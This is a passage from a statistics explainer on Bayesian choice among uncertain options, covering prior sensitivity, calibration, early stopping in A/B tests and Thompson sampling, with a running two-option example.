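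Defenders of Thompson sampling don't dispute this arithmetic. Chapelle and Li, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Thompson Sampling*, say that someone interested only in the immediate reward should choose the option with the highest predictive mean. The argument for Thompson sampling is that occasionally trying A provides information that later choices can use. If there are no later choices, or nobody records the result, the loss of 0.038 in the success rate brings no benefit.

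The guessing example fails this test even when the guesses are repeated. The guesser sees whether the event happened regardless of the guess, so a wrong guess gives no extra information. Matching can help only when the chooser learns about an option mainly by using it, as with advertisements, where nobody sees whether a visitor would have clicked on one that wasn't shown. In Chapelle and Li's advertising simulation, the average regret, or shortfall in the click rate, was 5.00 percent for always showing the advertisement with the highest mean, 3.81 percent for Thompson sampling, and 31.95 percent for choosing at random.

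### The winner of several draws

Between one draw and thousands lies the option of taking a handful and choosing whichever option wins most of them. If B wins each draw with probability p, it wins the majority of an odd number k with probability

$$q = \sum_{j > k/2} \binom{k}{j} p^j (1-p)^{k-j}.$$

The chance of choosing the truly better option is then qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) use these formulas in *One and Done?* to study how many draws are worth taking before a decision. For the running example, the formulas give these results:

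| Draws | Chance of choosing B | Chance of choosing the better option | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 69% | 0.060 |
| 3 | 90% | 75% | 0.042 |
| 5 | 95% | 78% | 0.033 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 81% | 0.023 |

Even numbers bring nothing. With two draws and a coin flip for ties, the chance of choosing B is the same as with one.

The first few draws provide most of the benefit. Suppose a decision-maker faces many two-option problems, and the probability p that the likelier option is best is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 1. One draw per decision raises the share of correct choices from 50 percent, the result of blind guessing, to 66.7 percent. Three draws raise it to 70 percent and five to 71.4, while unlimited draws reach only 75. A single draw falls furthest short of unlimited draws when p is 0.75, where it is right 62.5 percent of the time instead of 75. No number of draws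 helps much when p is near 0.5, and when p is near 1, the first draw almost always favors the likelier option.

Vul and colleagues proposed that people often behave as if they had considered only one or two possibilities because thinking takes time. Say a person has 100 seconds, needs one second to act, and earns a dollar for each correct choice. Blind guessing earns $50 on average. If considering one possibility takes another second, the person can make only 50 decisions and would have to get every one right to earn as much.

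Vul and colleagues conclude that when a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains, one draw is best if an action takes less time than about ten draws. By the formulas above, three draws become as good as one when an action takes as long as nine draws. When wrong answers carry no penalty, blind guessing is best until an action takes about three times as long as a draw, though Vul and colleagues give the figure as two. The best number of draws rises with the number of options. It reached 75 in their tests with up to 32 options, when draws were quickest relative to actions.

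If the argument is right, people should take more draws when more money is at stake. Vul and colleagues checked this against 25 published experiments in which people predicted uncertain events for rewards. They inferred the number of draws from how closely people's choices matched the probabilities, and found a correlation of 0.61 between the logarithm of that number and the logarithm of the amount at stake. The experiments differed in other respects, so this is moderate evidence that people adjust how long they think, and it doesn't show that they draw from a posterior.

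The time argument matters little to an analyst with a computer, which can produce 10,000 draws from two beta distributions in a fraction of a second. It could matter when a single draw takes a long time to produce. Vul and colleagues are considering exact, independent draws, and note that getting one from a Markov chain may take many iterations.

Taking more draws helps only if the analyst combines them properly. As the number of draws grows, counting wins leads to the option most likely to be best, while averaging the drawn values leads to the option with the highest mean. For A and B, both rules lead to B, but averaging gets there faster. The average of three draws favours B about 94 percent of the time, and the majority of three favours it only 90 percent of the time. When the rules disagree, counting more draws makes the choice worse. In the example with one option at exactly 1.0 and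 two with a mean of 0.9, a single draw selects the known option 27 percent of the time. As the number of counted draws grows, that chance falls towards zero, and the expected outcome falls from 0.927 towards 0.9.

Vul and colleagues discuss Russian roulette as an example of the weakness of deciding from few draws. One chamber in six holds a bullet, and firing an empty one brings a small reward. Someone who imagines three spins and goes with the majority pulls the trigger 93 percent of the time, and with five spins 96 percent. Someone who instead averages the values of the imagined outcomes, counting death as a catastrophe, refuses if any imagined spin lands on the bullet. This person still fires 83 percent of the time after one spin and 40 percent after five, and needs 26 spins to bring the figure below 1 percent.

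To remedy this, Vul and colleagues suggest drawing states with extreme outcomes more often than their probability warrants. The analyst then has to give those draws proportionately less weight in the average, or the danger will look more likely than it is. For one option and one rare disaster, computing the expected value exactly is simpler.

### Warnings from treatment rankings

Readers of a network meta-analysis can easily take the treatment with the highest probability of being best as a recommendation, even when it is only slightly better than the alternatives. *Multivariate and network meta-analysis of multiple outcomes and multiple treatments* gives an example involving drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack. One treatment had a 51.7 percent chance of being the most effective at preventing death within 30 to 35 days, compared with 21.5 and 18.3 percent for the next two.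 Its estimated effect was close to theirs, though, and the difference was unlikely to matter to patients. A doctor who preferred one of the other two because of cost or familiarity would give up very little by using it.

Chiocchia and colleagues add that a treatment with a high probability of being best also tends to have a high probability of being worst. In the example with one known and two uncertain options, each uncertain option is best with probability 36.5 percent and worst with probability 38.5 percent, while the known option is worst with probability 23 percent. The imprecise estimates that produce this pattern are common. *Extending DerSimonian and Laird's methodology to perform network meta‐analyses* (Jackson, Law and colleagues, 2015) cites a survey in which the median number of studies per comparison of two treatments was two.

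The best evidence on how much this changes real decisions comes from Ades and colleagues, who reanalysed ten network meta-analyses behind guidelines from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE). For each, they listed the treatments whose expected benefit was at least that of the standard treatment and within a clinically unimportant distance of the highest. They compared this list with the same number of treatments from the top of the ranking by probability of being best. The two lists agreed in six of the ten analyses. Lists taken from the ranking by SUCRA, the rescaled average rank, matched the first list in all ten. Four disagreements in ten is a high rate for a number that many readers treat as the answer, though the lists could differ by as little as one treatment.

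The same researchers offer a rule for people who want uncertainty to count against a treatment. They take the treatment's expected advantage over the standard one and subtract the expected loss from choosing it instead. If the expected advantage is 1, this "loss-adjusted" value falls to a half when the standard deviation is 2.3 and to zero when it is 3.6. Above that, the decision-maker would keep the standard treatment. Across the ten NICE analyses, the rule recommended between zero and three fewer treatments than choosing by expected benefit alone.

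With A as the standard, B's adjusted advantage is 0.196 − 0.023 = 0.173, so a cautious chooser still takes B. If one uncertain option in the three-option example had a mean of 1.1 instead of 0.9, its expected advantage over the known option would be 0.1 and its expected loss 0.75, giving an adjusted value of −0.65. Someone choosing by the highest mean would take the uncertain option, but someone choosing by adjusted value would take the known one, giving up 0.1 per use on average to avoid an option that could turn out several units worse.

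## Choosing the prior and measuring how much it matters

Nearly every calculation for A and B so far has used the uniform prior. Under that prior, B has an 80.8 percent chance of having the better average, as well as the higher mean and the lower expected loss. Someone who had seen many similar options, most of which succeeded about 20 percent of the time, could sensibly choose A after seeing the same 53 tries.

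### The running example under four priors

A Beta(α, β) prior has the same effect on the posterior as α imaginary successes and β imaginary failures, so its strength is α + β observations. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), has a strength of 2. The table also covers a prior with no counts, which Scott used for his plots, and two priors with a strength of 10, one centered around a success rate of 0.4 and the other around 0.2. The last two columns use the exact formula for two options, the first with B's actual record and the second with 20 successes in 30 tries.

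| Prior for both options | Prior mean | Posterior mean of A | Posterior mean of B | A is best, B at 2 of 3 | A is best, B at 20 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prior counts | none | 0.400 | 0.667 | 16.5% | 0.9% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 0.5 | 0.404 | 0.600 | 19.2% | 1.1% |
| Beta(4, 6) | 0.4 | 0.400 | 0.462 | 34.6% | 2.4% |
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.2 | 0.367 | 0.308 | 67.7% | 3.4% |

With B's actual record, A's chance of being best runs from about one in six to two in three, and under Beta(2, 8) A also has the higher mean. The reason is in the formula for the posterior mean. For an option with n tries and a prior of strength s,

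$$\text{posterior mean} = \frac{n}{n+s}\,(\text{observed rate}) + \frac{s}{n+s}\,(\text{prior mean}).$$

With a prior strength of 10, A's own record gets a weight of 50/60, or 83 percent, and B's gets 3/13, or 23 percent, so B's estimate comes mostly from the prior. Moving from no prior counts to Beta(2, 8) lowers A's mean by 3 percentage points and B's by 36.

The same formula gives the point at which the choice changes. Let m be the prior mean and s the strength, the same for both options. The two posterior means are equal when

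$$\frac{20+ms}{50+s} = \frac{2+ms}{3+s}, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad s = \frac{40}{18-47m}.$$

With a prior mean of 0.2, A becomes the better choice once the prior counts for more than about 4.7 observations. The threshold is 3.0 observations for a prior mean of 0.1 and 10.3 for a prior mean of 0.3. If the prior mean is above 18/47, or 0.383, B stays ahead however strong the prior is. That is why Beta(4, 6), which has a mean of 0.4, narrows B's lead but can't reverse it.

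At a prior mean of 0.2, A's probability of being best passes 50 percent at a slightly lower prior strength, about 4.2. Between 4.2 and 4.7, A is more likely to be best but B still has the higher mean, because B's posterior has a long upper tail. For someone who cares about the average outcome, 4.7 is the relevant threshold.

If B had 20 successes in 30 tries, no beta prior shared by both options could change the choice. Both options would have 20 successes, so their posterior means would have the same numerator, 20 + ms, and B's would have the smaller denominator. Changing the prior would still move A's chance of being best from 0.9 to 3.4 percent, a large relative change that doesn't affect the choice.

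So the sensitivity comes from the least-tested option. Kenney, He and Gu (2016), in *Prior Distributions for Ranking Problems*, reach a similar result for normal estimates with small errors. If an analyst ranks two options by posterior mean under a wrong prior, the extra loss is roughly proportional to (σ₁² − σ₂²)², where σ₁² and σ₂² are the error variances of the two estimates. When these variances are equal, the prior adjusts both estimates by the same rule and keeps their order, so a wrong prior adds no loss. The extra loss becomes large when one option has far less data than the other, as B does.

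### Priors meant to have no influence

A prior that is flat on one scale can be lopsided on another, so using a flat prior, as many analysts do, doesn't guarantee that the data alone determine the result. The first two rows of the table both use flat priors, but Beta(1, 1) is flat on the success rate, while the prior with no counts is flat on the log odds, log(θ/(1 − θ)), the scale that logistic regression uses. Software that fits A and B by logistic regression with a very wide normal prior on each option's log odds will therefore give a figure close to 16.5 percent rather than 19.2 percent.

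A very wide prior on the log odds also puts most of its probability on success rates near 0 or 1. A normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 100 gives a 96 percent prior probability that the rate is below 1 percent or above 99 percent. With a standard deviation of 2.5, which looks much more informative, that probability is under 7 percent. An analyst can catch this before fitting the model by drawing parameters from the prior, converting them to rates or simulated outcomes, and looking at the results. *From priors to performance* (2026), a paper on building priors from the results of earlier studies, runs this kind of check on several candidate priors and recommends paying special attention to sensitivity whenever the prior uses outside data.

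Flat priors also make it likely that the best of several options has a high rate. If ten options have independent uniform rates, the expected value of the highest is 10/11, or about 0.91, and there is an 89 percent chance that at least one exceeds 0.8. Hardly any shop would believe this about ten page layouts. The assumption matters most for options nobody has tried. If we compare A, with its 20 successes in 50 tries, to nine untried layouts under the uniform prior, A has a 0.07 percent chance of being the best of the ten. Under Beta(2, 8), its chance is about 39 percent.

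A prior that treats k options alike gives each a 1/k probability of being best before any data, as Scott notes. For A and B, that is 50 percent each. This is a fair starting point when nothing is known beforehand that distinguishes the options, but often something is. If A is an established design with no particular history and B is a new kind of design that usually does badly, the analyst might use Beta(1, 1) for A and Beta(2, 8) for B. B then starts with a 20 percent chance of being better, and after the data A has a 75.7 percent probability of being best.

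A further complaint is that flat priors produce probabilities that are too confident. *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, calls them "too strong" and adds that a more informative prior tends to give weaker, more plausible statements. That sounds backwards, since more information ought to make an analyst surer. The effect comes from what the extra information usually is, namely that real differences are small. Suppose the estimated difference between two options is z standard errors from zero, each standard error is σ, and true differences in this field have mean 0 and standard deviation V. The probability that the leading option is really better is

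$$\Phi\!\left(z\,\frac{V}{\sqrt{V^2+\sigma^2}}\right).$$

With a flat prior, V is infinite and the fraction is 1. An estimated lead of 2 points with a standard error of 1 gives a 97.7 percent probability that the leading option is better. If true differences have a standard deviation of only half a point, the same lead gives 81.4 percent.

Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, point out that the flat-prior probability equals 1 minus the one-sided p-value of an ordinary significance test. They also note that several commercial testing platforms offer flat or nearly flat priors as a default. On such a platform, a manager who reads "97.7 percent likely to be better" is seeing the equivalent of a one-sided p-value of about 0.023.

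### Priors for rating scales

Choosing a prior is harder when outcomes fall into ordered categories, such as a customer's rating from one to five stars or a patient's condition on a scale from full recovery to death. The analyst needs a prior for the probability of every category as well as one for the effect of each option. Analysts usually use the Dirichlet distribution for the category probabilities. It extends the beta distribution to more than two categories, with one prior count for each. *Pseudo-R2D2 prior for high-dimensional ordinal regression* (2025) favours it because the counts are easy to interpret. On a three-point scale, counts of (5, 1, 1) represent a belief that most responses will be in the first category, and equal counts represent no preference among the categories.

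Equal prior counts can still have a strong influence. Selman, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the effect of different non-informative prior specifications*, simulated medical trials that compared one treatment with a control on scales of 4, 10 or 30 categories. On the 30-category scale, one prior count per category amounts to 30 imaginary patients, and the smaller simulated trials had only 50 real patients at the first analysis.

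The choice of prior mattered most when most control patients fell at one end of the scale. In trials of 100 patients with a 30-point scale and a treatment that raised the odds of a better outcome by half, the treatment was declared superior 4.3 percent of the time with a wide normal prior on the treatment effect, and 31.9 percent of the time with a prior on the share of the variation in outcomes that the treatment explains. When control patients clustered at both ends, the normal prior had the higher rate, 43.8 percent compared with 25.7 percent. Widening the normal prior from a standard deviation of 2.5 to 100 made almost no difference in either case.

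Shrinking the prior counts towards zero reduced the bias in the skewed trials, but in some settings up to 18 percent of simulated trials then stopped early even though the treatment did nothing. Selman and colleagues recommend choosing the prior with the likely distribution of control outcomes in mind, for instance from pilot data, and repeating the analysis under other priors. They also tried six priors for the treatment effect on real data from a trial of blood thinners in patients with COVID-19, and all six gave similar estimates with wide uncertainty. With several options, an uneven bias could also change which one comes out first, but they simulated only trials with two groups.

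### Priors based on similar options

The alternative is to put real knowledge in the prior. A useful source is the record of similar options. Suppose a shop's earlier layouts had true success rates with mean m and standard deviation d. The beta distribution with the same mean and spread has strength

$$s = \frac{m(1-m)}{d^2} - 1.$$

With m = 0.2 and d = 0.12, the strength is 10.1, so the prior is very nearly Beta(2, 8). Here d must be the spread of the true rates. Observed rates vary more than true rates because each comes from a limited number of tries, so the analyst has to subtract that extra variation or the prior will be too weak.

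Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the data and then treats it as known. A hierarchical model estimates the prior and the options' averages together, so the results reflect uncertainty about the prior. Both methods pull each option's estimate towards the group average, more strongly when the option has less data.

Kenney and colleagues show why this is needed with 300 fair coins, of which 100 are tossed six times, 100 eight times and 100 ten times. Ranking the coins by their share of heads puts mostly six-toss coins at the top, by luck. On average, 1.6 of the 100 six-toss coins land heads every time, compared with 0.1 of the 100 ten-toss coins. A prior estimated from all 300 coins would reflect how little the coins differ and pull the leaders' estimated chances of heads back to about one half.

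This correction can go too far. The group is commonly modeled with a normal distribution, whose thin tails make very large true values practically impossible. For example, one option might have an estimated effect of 10 with a standard error of 2, and another an effect of 6 with a standard error of 0.5. Under a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the posterior means are 5.0 and 5.6, so the second option ranks higher. An exponential prior with the same scale of 2 subtracts half the error variance from each estimate, which gives 8.0 and 5.9, so the first option ranks higher. That seems more sensible, because even two standard errors below its estimate, the first option's effect would equal the second option's estimate.

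Kenney and colleagues found the same pattern in genetic data on type 2 diabetes, where the normal prior ranked a variant with a large and clearly real effect below many variants with tiny, precisely measured ones. They prove that a prior whose tails are too heavy does, at worst, about as well as ranking by the raw estimates. A prior whose tails are too thin can do far worse if the true effects include a few very large ones. They recommend the exponential distribution as a general-purpose prior for identifying the top-ranked items.

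A prior estimated from past results is also only as good as the collection of past results. For A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product, Schultzberg and Frånberg describe a prior with two parts. A fraction of changes has no effect at all, and the effects of the rest follow a normal distribution around zero. The estimates become reliable at around 200 past experiments, and measuring many things in each of a few experiments is no substitute, because results from one experiment are correlated. They describe three ways to spoil such a prior that more data of the same kind won't fix:

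- keeping only the successful experiments, which makes it look as if every change has an effect
- combining product areas in which changes work at different rates
- combining measures that are easy to move with measures that hardly ever move

In the simulations, the correct prior gave the most accurate estimates, with a mean squared error of 0.0027. A conventional sequential test without a prior had an error of 0.0059, and a prior estimated only from winners had an error of 0.0045. A prior estimated from data mixed from two product areas had an error of 0.0104, worse than using no prior, because it overstated how common large effects are.

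An analyst who can't decide between priors can mix them and let the data adjust the weights, which Schultzberg and Frånberg mention as a safeguard. For example, the last three priors in the first table could start with equal weight, with the same prior assumed to apply to both options. Compared with Beta(1, 1), the observed data are 2.5 times as probable under Beta(4, 6) and 0.38 times as probable under Beta(2, 8). The updated weights are 65 percent for Beta(4, 6), 25 percent for Beta(1, 1) and 10 percent for Beta(2, 8), and A's chance of being best is 34 percent. The weights would probably shift much more with ten options, because two give little information about the group they come from.

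### Testing whether the choice depends on the prior

The aim of a sensitivity analysis is to find out whether reasonable people with different priors would choose differently. It has four steps.

1. Write down the main prior and a few alternatives that informed people might hold, including a sceptical one, before looking at the results.
2. Compute each option's posterior mean, expected loss and probability of being best under every prior.
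3. Vary the prior's mean and strength until the choice changes, and ask whether anyone could reasonably hold a prior like that.
4. Report the range of results and the point where the choice changes, along with the main result.

For A and B, the report might state that B has an 81 percent chance of having the better success rate under a uniform prior, and between 32 and 84 percent under the alternatives considered. It would add that the choice switches to A if similar options succeed about 20 percent of the time and this experience is given the weight of at least five tries. A reader who knows the field can then decide. For 20 successes in 30 tries, the report could be one sentence long, because B is the choice under all four priors.

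#### Reweighting existing draws

Refitting the model under each prior is the simplest way to do step 2, but a large model may take hours to fit. The analyst can often reuse the existing draws by giving each one a weight, the ratio of the new prior's density to the old one's at that draw:

$$w_i = \frac{p_{\text{new}}(\theta^{(i)})}{p_{\text{old}}(\theta^{(i)})}, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, I_k(\theta^{(i)})}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

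The data don't appear in the weight because the likelihood is the same under both priors and cancels. In the three rounds from the previous section, A and B had rates of 0.38 and 0.71, then 0.44 and 0.29, then 0.41 and 0.66. Changing the uniform prior to Beta(2, 8) gives each round a weight proportional to θ(1 − θ)⁷ for A's rate times the same expression for B's. The second round gets 97 percent of the weight because it is the only one in which B's rate is low. A won that round, so A's share of wins rises from one third to 97 percent.

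Three rounds have effectively become one. The effective sample size of weighted draws measures this loss:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}.$$

Reweighting 10,000 draws under the uniform prior to Beta(2, 8) gives an effective sample size of about 1,790. The estimated 67.7 percent probability that A is best then has a standard error of about one percentage point, which is good enough here.

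Reweighting draws from a narrow prior to a wider one doesn't work. Under the uniform prior, B's rate has an 18 percent chance of exceeding 0.8. Under Beta(2, 8) that chance is 0.006 percent, so 10,000 draws will contain about one such value, or none. Weighting can't recover a region with no draws, and the effective sample size may look adequate because the draws that would have exposed the problem are missing. Analysts should therefore start from the wider prior and reweight towards the narrower ones.

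#### Strengthening and weakening the prior

Kallioinen, Paananen and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting and diagnosing prior and likelihood sensitivity with power-scaling*, automate the check in software that doesn't need to refit the model. They raise the prior density to a power α close to 1, where values above 1 strengthen the prior and values below 1 weaken it. Each draw then gets the weight p(θ)^(α−1). To catch the failure described above, they fit a curve to the largest weights, which smooths them and produces a warning when a few draws dominate.

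They measure how far the posterior moves from the original as the prior gets stronger or weaker, and treat a value of 0.05 or more as a sign of sensitivity. For a standard normal posterior, that corresponds to a shift of about 0.3 standard deviations when α doubles. They also strengthen and weaken the likelihood in the same way, which resembles adding or removing data, and compare the two results. If the posterior changes in both cases, the prior and the data probably disagree. If it changes with the prior but hardly with the likelihood, the data are weak.

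In one example, Kallioinen and colleagues predict body fat from thirteen measurements, with the same normal prior on every coefficient. The estimates looked reasonable, but the check flagged the coefficient for wrist size, and only that one, with a sensitivity of 0.12 to the prior and 0.09 to the likelihood. Wrist size varies much less than waist size, so a given change in wrist size goes with a larger change in body fat than the same change in waist size. The prior was therefore loose for the other coefficients but tight for this one. When they rescaled the priors to suit each measurement, the wrist coefficient moved from −1.45 to −1.86 and the check no longer flagged it.

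However, they caution against adjusting priors until the warnings stop. They changed this prior because it was informative by accident. If someone had chosen it based on real knowledge, a warning would have been a reason to reconsider it but not necessarily to change it.

Power-scaling can't detect sensitivity to a uniform prior, because a uniform density raised to any power is still uniform. The check therefore shows no sensitivity to Beta(1, 1), the prior under which B's lead is most open to question. It does detect sensitivity to Beta(2, 8). Squaring that density gives Beta(3, 15), which raises A's chance of being best from 67.7 to 82.6 percent. Power-scaling also can't move a prior's peak, which is at 0.125 for both Beta(2, 8) and Beta(3, 15), so an analyst who suspects that the prior is centred in the wrong place has to try other priors directly.

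The parameter that responds most to the prior isn't always the one that matters for the choice, so it is best to track how the expected losses or win probabilities change. In Rosenberger and colleagues' reanalyses of the smoking-cessation and cancer trials, the rankings stayed similar under vague and informative priors, but those priors differed only in the between-study standard deviation they expected. The vague prior had a median of 2.5, and the informative ones had medians of roughly 0.37 for the smoking data and 0.34 for the cancer data. The change probably mattered little because each network had more than twenty studies, which gave a good estimate of the standard deviation. The prior for the treatment effects stayed very wide throughout, so the comparison doesn't test how much a sceptical one would matter.

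### When an 80 percent chance means 80 percent

A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 40 percent of the days that the forecaster gives a 40 percent chance of rain. *Yes, checking calibration of probability forecasts is part of Bayesian statistics* (2012), another post on Gelman's blog, defines the Bayesian version in the same way, so an event should happen in a share p of the cases in which the model gives it probability p. Applied to choices, an option that gets an 80 percent chance of being best should be best in 80 percent of such cases.

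Bayesian probabilities have this property automatically when the truth comes from the prior. Stan's *Bayes is calibrated by construction* gives the argument in a few lines. Draw parameters θ from the prior, then draw data y from the model with those parameters. The probability of getting that pair is

$$p(\theta)\,p(y \mid \theta) = p(y)\,p(\theta \mid y).$$

The right side describes the same pairs, but with the data drawn first and the parameters then drawn from the posterior. Among all simulated worlds that produced the same data, the true parameters therefore follow the posterior. If B has an 80 percent posterior probability of being best, B is best in 80 percent of those worlds.

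Each row of the first table can be read as the result of a simulation. If we draw many pairs of success rates from Beta(1, 1), simulate the tries, and keep the pairs that produce 20 successes in 50 tries for A and 2 in 3 for B, then B has the higher rate in 80.8 percent of the pairs we keep. If we draw the pairs from Beta(2, 8) instead, B has the higher rate in 32.3 percent. An analyst who used the uniform prior when the rates came from Beta(2, 8) would report an 81 percent chance that B is better, but B would be better in only about a third of such cases. More simulation from the posterior would not reveal the error, because the error is in the prior.

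#### Checking the computation

The same property provides a good test of a program. The analyst draws the true rates from the prior, simulates data, runs the whole analysis, and records each option's estimated probability of being best and whether it was best. Over a few thousand repetitions, options given a probability of around 80 percent should be best about 80 percent of the time. A clear departure from this means the code or the sampler is wrong, since the prior is correct by design.

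The more common form of this test, simulation-based calibration, checks each parameter instead. The *QOI-Check* paper argues that quantities computed after the model is fitted need their own check, because they combine several parameters and leave more room for mistakes. The probability of being best is one such quantity. A check of the individual success rates would never catch an error in how a program pairs draws or splits ties.

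Averaging over the whole prior can hide errors. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) describes samplers that fail only for some data sets, which may be too rare under the prior to affect the average. Errors in opposite directions can also cancel. The paper's version of the test draws parameters from the posterior given the real data, simulates another data set from them, and fits the model to both data sets together. It then checks that the starting parameters look like draws from the new posterior. In a model with 50 groups of five observations, this version exposed a sampling problem that the ordinary test missed. Neither test can show whether the prior suits the real world.

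#### Particular truths and early stopping

Calibration holds on average over the prior but is not guaranteed for any particular pair of true rates. Suppose A's true rate is 0.4 and B's is 0.3, with 50 tries of A and three of B as before. Under the uniform prior, the estimated probability that B is best will be at least 80 percent in about 13 percent of such experiments, even though B is worse.

The same distinction resolves much of the disagreement about stopping tests early. Many people who run tests check the results every day and stop when one option seems far enough ahead. *Continuous Monitoring of A/B Tests without Pain* (2016) proves that posterior odds remain valid under any stopping rule that depends only on past and present data. If the odds in favour of a real effect are 4 to 1 when the test stops, the probability that there is no effect is 1 in 5. The proof assumes that the prior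 is correct. The paper proposes learning the prior from historical tests, assuming that the current test resembles them.

*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) accepts that the result holds on average over the prior, but objects that analysts often use a default prior even though nobody believes it describes their field. In the paper's simulations, the announced odds didn't match the actual frequencies at particular effect sizes, even without early stopping, and stopping early made the mismatch worse. The default prior in those simulations is mathematically convenient, but there is no reason to expect real effects to follow it.

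With a flat prior on the difference between two options, there is no longer even a guarantee that holds on average over the prior. A flat distribution over an unlimited range has no finite total, so no true difference can be drawn from it. Schultzberg and Frånberg simulated tests of two identical options, with up to 5,000 observations of each, and stopped each test the first time the flat-prior probability that the new option was better passed 95 percent. The new option passed that threshold in 30 percent of the tests.

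## Repeating the choice as data come in

A shop that shows one of two layouts to each visitor makes the same choice thousands of times, and each visitor adds a result to the data. Choosing by a single draw gives a slightly worse expected result on any one choice, but the data it gathers can improve later choices enough to make up for the loss. Thompson sampling repeats the draw for each visitor, using the data collected so far.

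1. Draw one value of every option's expected outcome from the current posterior.
2. Choose the option with the highest drawn value.
3. Use that option and observe the outcome.
4. Update the posterior and go back to step 1.

The table below shows four visitors, starting from Beta(21, 31) for A and Beta(3, 2) for B. The second column comes from the exact formula, but the loop needs only the draws.

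| Visitor | A's chance of being best | Draw for A | Draw for B | Layout shown | Result | New posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.2% | 0.38 | 0.71 | B | no sale | B: Beta(3, 3) |
| 2 | 33.0% | 0.44 | 0.52 | B | sale | B: Beta(4, 3) |
| 3 | 19.7% | 0.41 | 0.29 | A | no sale | A: Beta(21, 32) |
| 4 | 18.6% | 0.36 | 0.63 | B | sale | B: Beta(5, 3) |
| 5 | 10.6% | | | | | |

A shop that always showed the layout with the highest mean could get stuck on the worse one. If B's next three visitors bought nothing, B's mean would fall to 3/8, below A's 0.404. The shop would switch to A and might never go back, since B's estimate can't change while nobody sees B. Even if B's true rate is 0.6, there is a 6.4 percent chance that its next three visitors buy nothing. Thompson sampling would still show B to 42 percent of visitors at that point.

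### Regret

The usual measure of performance is regret, the total shortfall compared with someone who knew the best option from the start. Write μ_i for the expected outcome of option i and I_t for the option chosen in round t. Over T rounds the regret is

$$R_T = E\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(\max_i \mu_i - \mu_{I_t}\Big)\right].$$

If the true rates are 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, every use of A adds 0.2 to the regret. This is the regret for one fixed pair of rates. Averaging it over all pairs, weighted by the prior, gives the Bayesian regret.

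For a fixed problem, Thompson sampling gradually stops using the worse options. Han (2026), in *Thompson sampling*, studies the version with normal posteriors and a known standard deviation σ for single outcomes. An option whose average falls short of the best by Δ ends up with about

$$\frac{2\sigma^2 \ln T}{\Delta^2}$$

uses in T rounds, once T is very large. Lai and Robbins showed in 1985 that, when outcomes are normal, no rule that does well on every problem can use such an option less often on average in the long run. Each use costs Δ, so the option contributes about 2σ² ln T/Δ to the regret, and the regret per round shrinks towards zero.

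This formula gives higher regret for smaller gaps, but regret actually rises only up to a point. Kalvit and Zeevi (2021) explain in *A Closer Look at the Worst-case Behavior of Multi-armed Bandit Algorithms* that telling two options apart takes about 1/Δ² tries. T rounds are therefore too few to detect a gap much smaller than 1/√T, but choosing the worse option adds little regret when the gap is that small. So the hardest problems have gaps of around 1/√T, and their regret is around √T.

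Averaged over the prior, the regret has a limit that doesn't depend on the gaps. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, prove that with K options and outcomes between 0 and 1 the Bayesian regret is at most 14√(KT), whatever the prior, as long as the true rates really come from it. They add that for some priors every possible method has a regret of at least √(KT)/20, so only the constant leaves room for improvement. For realistic numbers of options a bound that Cai and colleagues take from earlier work is much tighter. It limits the regret per round to

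$$\sqrt{\frac{K \ln K}{2T}}.$$

The posterior after the first 53 tries can serve as the prior here. If the uniform prior was right, a shop that commits to B now loses an average of 0.023 sales per visitor, or about 2,280 sales over 100,000 visitors. With Thompson sampling, it loses at most 263 on average over the same number of visitors. From about 1,300 visitors onwards, the upper limit on Thompson sampling's average loss is lower than the average loss from committing to B.

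### The current probability and the share so far

In the table, one visitor in four saw A. The average of A's four probabilities is 22.6 percent, and A's probability of being best after the fourth visitor is 10.6 percent. If the analyst then stops updating and repeats steps 1 and 2 many times, A will win 10.6 percent of the repetitions, by the matching property proved earlier. The share of past visitors who saw A estimates an average of probabilities that kept changing as data came in, so it is usually an out-of-date estimate of A's current chance of being best.

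Under the model, the expected upward and downward revisions to A's probability of being best cancel out, so its expected value at any later round is still 19.2 percent. An average of 192 of the next 1,000 visitors will therefore see A whether or not the shop updates the model along the way. The number stays close to 192 with a frozen posterior, but if the shop keeps updating, a long run ends up almost entirely on one layout, which is A in about 19 percent of runs and B in the rest. Kalkanlı (2020), in *Asymptotic Convergence of Thompson Sampling*, proves that the choices identify the best option in the limit whenever the Bayesian regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

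Even then, a worse option's share of all uses falls more slowly than its probability of being chosen in the next round. If its number of uses grows like ln T, the share falls like (ln T)/T and the probability falls like 1/T.

When two options are equally good, both the current probability that one is better and its share of past choices can drift. *Inference for Batched Bandits* (2020) shows that after a large first batch of data on two equal options, the posterior probability that one of them is better is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. In one experiment out of twenty it exceeds 95 percent, and the next batch would then go almost entirely to that option even though the other is just as good.

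Kalvit and Zeevi give exact results for the share in two extreme cases, using Thompson sampling with uniform priors. Suppose both options always succeed, and the chooser has used them n₁ and n₂ times. The posteriors are Beta(n₁+1, 1) and Beta(n₂+1, 1), and the probability of choosing the first option next is

$$\frac{n_1+1}{n_1+n_2+2}.$$

The option with more uses is more likely to get the next one, as in the urn that gains one ball of the drawn kind after each draw. After 10,000 rounds the first option is equally likely to have had any number of uses from 0 to 10,000, so there is a 20 percent chance that one of the two identical options has had less than a tenth of the uses. If both options always fail, the numerator becomes n₂+1, so the less-used option is more likely to be chosen and each option's share of the uses approaches one half.

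Upper confidence bound rules, the best-known alternative to Thompson sampling, divide their choices more evenly. They add a bonus to each option's observed average, which shrinks as the option is used more, and choose the option with the highest total. Kalvit and Zeevi prove that, in the long run, these rules choose two equally good options equally often.

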